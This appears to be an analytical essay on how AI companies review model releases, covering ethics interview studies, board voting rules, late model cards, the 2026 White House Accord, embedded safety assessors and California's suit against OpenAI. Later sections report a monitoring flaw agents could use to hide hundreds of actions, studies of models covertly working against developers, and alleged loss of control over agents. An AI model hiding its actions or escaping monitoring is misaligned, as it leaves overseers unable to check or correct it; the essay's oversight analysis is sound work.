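Companies could adopt a metric for ethics, but it is hard to choose the target. Dave's colleagues told him that everything would change if the chief executive made one of the North Star metrics about fairness. When an ethics worker recommended tools for measuring bias, engineers asked him whether the target was 80% or 85%, and he often had no clear answer. The law doesn't set one, and the right figure depends on what the system does and whom it affects. Google's fairness scores before Bard's launch raised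 the same difficulty.

The launch date adds to the problem. Teams often consulted ethics staff after they had trained a model, when a serious objection would mean either rushed work or a delayed launch. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought much of the resulting anger would disappear if teams sought advice earlier. That seems right for design problems, but it would help less when the right advice is to drop the product, since a product manager has little reason to seek that advice early.

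Metcalf and colleagues attribute these habits to three beliefs they think are common in the industry. The first is that talented engineers are well placed to judge the ethical effects of their own work. The second is that a technical tool can solve most problems, including ethical ones. The third is that the market limits what a company can afford to do. They worry that a company guided by these beliefs will adopt checklists that give an "illusion of completion".

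They compare this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which NASA engineers and managers followed their risk procedures conscientiously but gradually came to accept signs of danger as normal. A review council could make the same mistake if it treated each exception as a precedent for a slightly larger one. The comparison is plausible, but 17 interviews can't establish that the three beliefs cause the failures. Checklists are also easier to defend than the paper suggests, because some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that a checklist wouldn't fix a product but would bring it to the attention of an expert who might.

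### What a reorganisation can undo

James had three managers during a three-month internship. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned, so he couldn't avoid repeating projects others had already tried. He thought the company experimented with its organisation chart the way it tested versions of its website.

Reorganisations are especially damaging to people whose influence depends on personal relationships. Suppose a product manager promises a reviewer that her team will replace a biased dataset before the next release, then moves to another division. Her successor may not know about the promise, and no rule requires him to keep it. The reviewer has to start again with a stranger who has a new deadline. A written condition from a council would be more likely to survive the change, provided someone still had the job of checking it.

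The evidence for this obstacle is thinner than for the other two. Several people mentioned reorganisations to Ali and colleagues, but the fullest example comes from one intern, whose short stay may have made the company seem more chaotic than it was. Still, the obstacle helps explain why breaking up ethics teams, as Microsoft and Google did, could weaken reviews even if the written rules stayed the same. Staff departures can have a similar effect, and some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees left their organisations within about a year of speaking to them.

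### Whether the obstacles remain

The broadest recent evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies of people working in industry. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review.

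Recent studies have found progress. Early studies often described responsible AI as improvised work by a few enthusiasts, while those since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular tests for bias, and internal audits. Some companies have made documentation part of employees' performance targets, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody gets credit for this work. Recent studies also describe steering committees and oversight boards with members from several departments.

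Much of this comparison is between different people at different companies, so the results may partly reflect who agreed to take part. In a study included in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which is a better way to detect change. They thought the industry had begun to treat AI ethics as more important. But this is their impression of a change in attitudes, and attitudes are easier to change than who can stop a launch.

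More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often put other AI development ahead of responsible AI work. More than 120 also find that practitioners lack some of the expertise they need, and several recent ones suggest that generative AI has made this worse. A general-purpose chatbot can produce so many kinds of answer that it is hard even to define a fair one. The totals combine all years, so they can't show whether the problems are becoming less common. But Deng and colleagues cite studies from throughout the period, which suggests that the obstacles reported in the early interviews haven't gone away.

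*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for responsible AI, looks more closely at one technology organisation. The researchers sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a governance employee and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the templates, checklists and audits, but found it more pressing that staff felt disconnected from these tools and resisted using them.

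Watching meetings is a useful check on interviews, since people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. The attitude in the title would also undermine any council that relies on employees to report their own projects, however well it is designed. But the fieldwork took place at a single organisation between April and November 2023. It confirms that resistance outlasted the first wave of ethics programmes there, but provides little evidence of what companies do in 2026.

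### Why interviews can't count prevented harm

None of these studies measures how much harm a review prevented. An interviewee can describe a product manager who ignored her, but she usually can't know what would have happened if he had listened. Successful reviews are also easy to overlook. If a reviewer persuades an engineer over lunch to remove a dangerous feature, the released product shows no sign of the feature, and the engineer may later remember the change as his own idea.

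Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. More ambitious studies would need companies' cooperation. A researcher might, for instance, compare the harm caused by similar products that did and didn't go through a review. But companies probably send their riskiest products to review, so the reviewed products could cause more harm than the others even if the reviews worked well.

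Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies also rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, and Microsoft's published caseload does not include the number of refusals. This makes it hard to credit a council that does its job. Companies can study a competitor's public scandal in detail but seldom hear about decisions that prevented scandals. Metcalf and colleagues think companies therefore copy each other's defences against the last disaster and share the same blind spots.

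Even people inside a company may not know what its reviewers do. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to estimate how common this is, but product managers are the people such a team needs to reach.

### The choices in designing a board

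The interviews suggest that reviewers need more formal authority, and some practitioners have asked for a lot of it. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted employees, internal committees, investors or directors to be able to veto AI systems, with nobody able to overrule them. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were more sympathetic to the idea than most executives would be. They also didn't have to decide what happens when one committee vetoes a product that another considers safe.

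Schuett and colleagues take a more cautious approach in their paper on AI ethics boards. They set out five choices that a company has to make:

1. **Duties.** A board could advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or receive complaints from whistleblowers. It could do several of these.
2. **Legal form.** It could be part of the company or a separate organisation with a contract.
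3. **Members.** The company has to decide how they join and leave, how many there are, what they know, how much time they give, and whether it pays them.
4. **Decisions.** The rules cover the majority, the minimum attendance, conflicts of interest, and whether the result is binding.
5. **Resources.** The board needs money, information and sometimes outside experts.

The paper analyzes design options, with examples from existing boards, but doesn't test which boards prevent more harm. Its authors doubt that any one design suits every company. They regard a board as an extra layer of protection whose value depends mostly on its members, but they also use an invented example to argue that rules which look like formalities can change what a board does.

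### One vote under four rules

A company has built a model that helps small biology laboratories plan experiments. The company's internal board has 11 members, and at least six must attend for a valid vote. Eight attend the meeting. Five want to hold back the model until a virologist has checked its advice, and three want to release it. The board's rules determine whether five votes are enough to hold it back.

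| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of those present can stop a launch | 5 against | Stopped |
| A majority of all members can stop a launch | 6 against | Released |
| Two-thirds of those present can stop a launch | 6 against | Released |
| A majority of those present must approve a launch | 5 in favour | Stopped |

The members have the same evidence and opinions in every row. Under the second rule, the three absent members in effect vote for release, although they may never have read the file. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board can be biased towards inaction if it requires too large a majority or too many members to be present. Under the first three rules, inaction allows the release, but under the fourth it prevents it, so a harmless product might wait for months because members disagree about details.

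The date of the meeting can also matter. If two of the objectors are on holiday, six members attend and split three to three. Three votes are too few to stop the launch under the first rule and too few to approve it under the fourth. Schuett and colleagues also propose that members with a conflict of interest abstain. If one of the three supporters manages the product and has to leave the room, the objectors lead by three votes to two, but the vote isn't valid because only five members remain.

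Appointments can also reverse the result. Suppose two objectors' terms end before the company finishes the next version of the model, which carries the same risk. The chief executive replaces them with the heads of sales and product development, who both want to release it. The eight members now vote five to three in favour, so the model can launch under all four rules. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own future members and the company can't remove anyone because of how they voted. However, members may keep choosing people who agree with them.

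The other choices affect whether the board has anything to vote on. If the board's duties cover only "releases", a trial at 20 laboratories might escape review, as Microsoft's early test in India reportedly did. If only the chief executive can call a meeting, the board can't respond quickly when one of those laboratories reports a dangerous answer. If the board has its own budget, it can hire the virologist that week instead of asking the product's manager to pay for someone who might delay the launch.

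## How outsiders can check that a review took place

Most of the evidence that a review took place stays inside the company. A typical review produces an intake form, test results, minutes, a recommendation, and messages between the reviewers and the product team. The launch produces others, such as an approval in the release software and a log of when users got access. Outsiders see these records only if the company publishes them, an employee leaks them, or someone with legal power demands them.

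Proving that a council met is much easier than proving that anyone followed its advice. Suppose a council meets on 3 March to discuss a chatbot for schools and recommends a delay until engineers fix a filter that misses messages about self-harm. Minutes dated 3 March would prove that the council met. To find out whether the company followed the advice, an outsider would also need the executive's decision, the launch date, and a test of the filter in the version pupils used. If the chatbot launched on 10 March with the old filter, the company could still truthfully say that its council had reviewed it.

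| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety report | Which tests the company says it ran | What the reviewers recommended |
| Employee's account | That someone skipped, hurried or overruled a particular review | How often this happens |
| Court documents and testimony | Who said what, and when | Anything the lawyers had no reason to ask about |
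| Outside auditor's report | Whether the records and safeguards the auditor saw match the company's claims | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Regulator's investigation | Whether the company met a legal duty | Whether a lawful launch was wise |

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). In May Google said a fuller technical report would accompany the final version, and a longer report appeared in late June.

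That August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". At an international summit in 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outside organisations had helped to test them. The lawmakers also objected that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

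The lawmakers complained mainly about publication, and Google responded mainly about testing, so both could be right. Google may have finished its tests and internal review in March and written them up in April. The late card is therefore weak evidence that Google skipped a review. But for three weeks the public used a model that outsiders had little means of checking. Publishing a report after launch also makes it harder to tell what the reviewers knew when they approved the model, because staff can add later results.

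Google could solve this problem by giving a date for each test and for the final approval. The lawmakers similarly asked Google to publish evaluations on a set timetable, name the outside testers, and give the exact timing of their work. They also asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access, so that a public preview would count as a release. Similar ambiguity about what counts as deployment may explain why Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it.

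Nolan reports that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That judgement may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't tell from a missing report whether reviewers examined the model and found little to worry about, or never examined it.

### Employees and courts

Much of the evidence about skipped or overruled reviews has come from current and former employees. They can describe advice that a company would never publish, as the people who told reporters about the Bard evaluation did. But most see only part of the process, and anonymous accounts are hard to check. OpenAI's staff should be better witnesses than most because they can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

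Speaking to outsiders can be risky for employees. By November 2026 OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI apparently dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, thezvi writes. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

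Courts can compel people to testify and companies to produce documents. The Musk trial produced sworn testimony about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but the testimony came about two and a half years after the model was announced, and the jury did not have to settle the question. Lawsuits also cover only the few launches that someone has a legal reason to dispute.

### The White House Accord

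On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

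1. Technical and operational controls. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company deals with the problems they find.

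The fourth layer could help directors who don't trust what the chief executive tells them. Reports straight from the internal team and an auditor would give them a better chance of catching a mistake like the one Altman reportedly made about the three GPT-4 features. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could presumably receive these reports.

The Accord is less useful to people outside the company. It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that checked very different things. An auditor could test a monitoring system thoroughly without asking whether the release council had met, because the Accord covers controls and doesn't specifically mention release decisions. A company that skips the audit breaks a promise, but the Accord creates no new law requiring one. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according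 to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The assessors OpenAI agreed to admit

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months and has access to material that ordinary outside testers never see. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded assessors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

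In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' company-issued devices never left the building.

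OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the researchers found problems, but they have to rely on OpenAI's statement that it fixed them.

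*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole, which an attacker could otherwise exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that executives ignored a review, because publishing it immediately poses no comparable danger.

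On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its assignment.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
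|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and model versions from that run; a second assessment, on monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
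| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish something an employee has told it, such as that reviewers had opposed a launch, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limited its conclusions.

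Critics said this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without being approved by OpenAI in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors too. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

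OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

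Companies have good reasons to limit outsiders' access, since an assessor could take trade secrets to a competitor. But Slack messages would be especially useful for checking reviews. They could show, for example, that someone had removed an objection from a report before executives saw it, as reportedly happened with Bard.

The larger problem here is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could go well without showing whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed a particular launch. The closest thing to such a check is a follow-on study of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce intend to run in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

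*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Short visits are better suited to answering a single technical question than to checking reviews, because a company could follow its procedure carefully only while the assessors were there. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or if their findings have little influence on decisions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December, researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on Apollo's access could keep it from reaching a firm conclusion.

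### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents its "technical and organizational protocols". If a company's framework promises a safety review before each release, skipping one could break the law as well as an internal rule. But the company writes the framework, so it has an incentive to make vague promises that are almost impossible to break, such as that reviewers "may" examine a model.

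The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Act doesn't require a review council, so a regulator could find a company's risk assessment adequate whether a council, a single officer or the chief executive had approved it.

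Annual audits are due to begin in Illinois in 2028. An auditor could compare a company's list of launches with its list of reviews and look for launches without a review. The audit would probably come months after some of those launches, but a company that expects one has a reason to keep its records in order.

Regulators can also make private agreements with a company, which are harder for outsiders to follow. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, examined the commitments OpenAI made to state attorneys general when it restructured. It saw early signs that the non-profit was exercising less oversight than those agreements intended, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information wasn't public.

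### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it announced its assessors. He alleges that OpenAI's handling of dangerous models created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the Associated Press, he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

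California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. It also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and notifying the affected organisations.

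The reported allegations are that safeguards were missing, monitoring was poor and assurances were misleading, not that OpenAI skipped an internal review its rules required. The suit could still produce evidence about reviews if Bonta's lawyers obtain the records of whoever approved the experiments.

Even a state with subpoena power may find it hard to check that a review took place. The complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages that described some incidents in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A request for everything about the Hugging Face attack leaves a company a lot of room to decide what is relevant. It would have less if the state asked for every recommendation the Safety Advisory Group made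 in June and July 2026, and the decision that followed each one.
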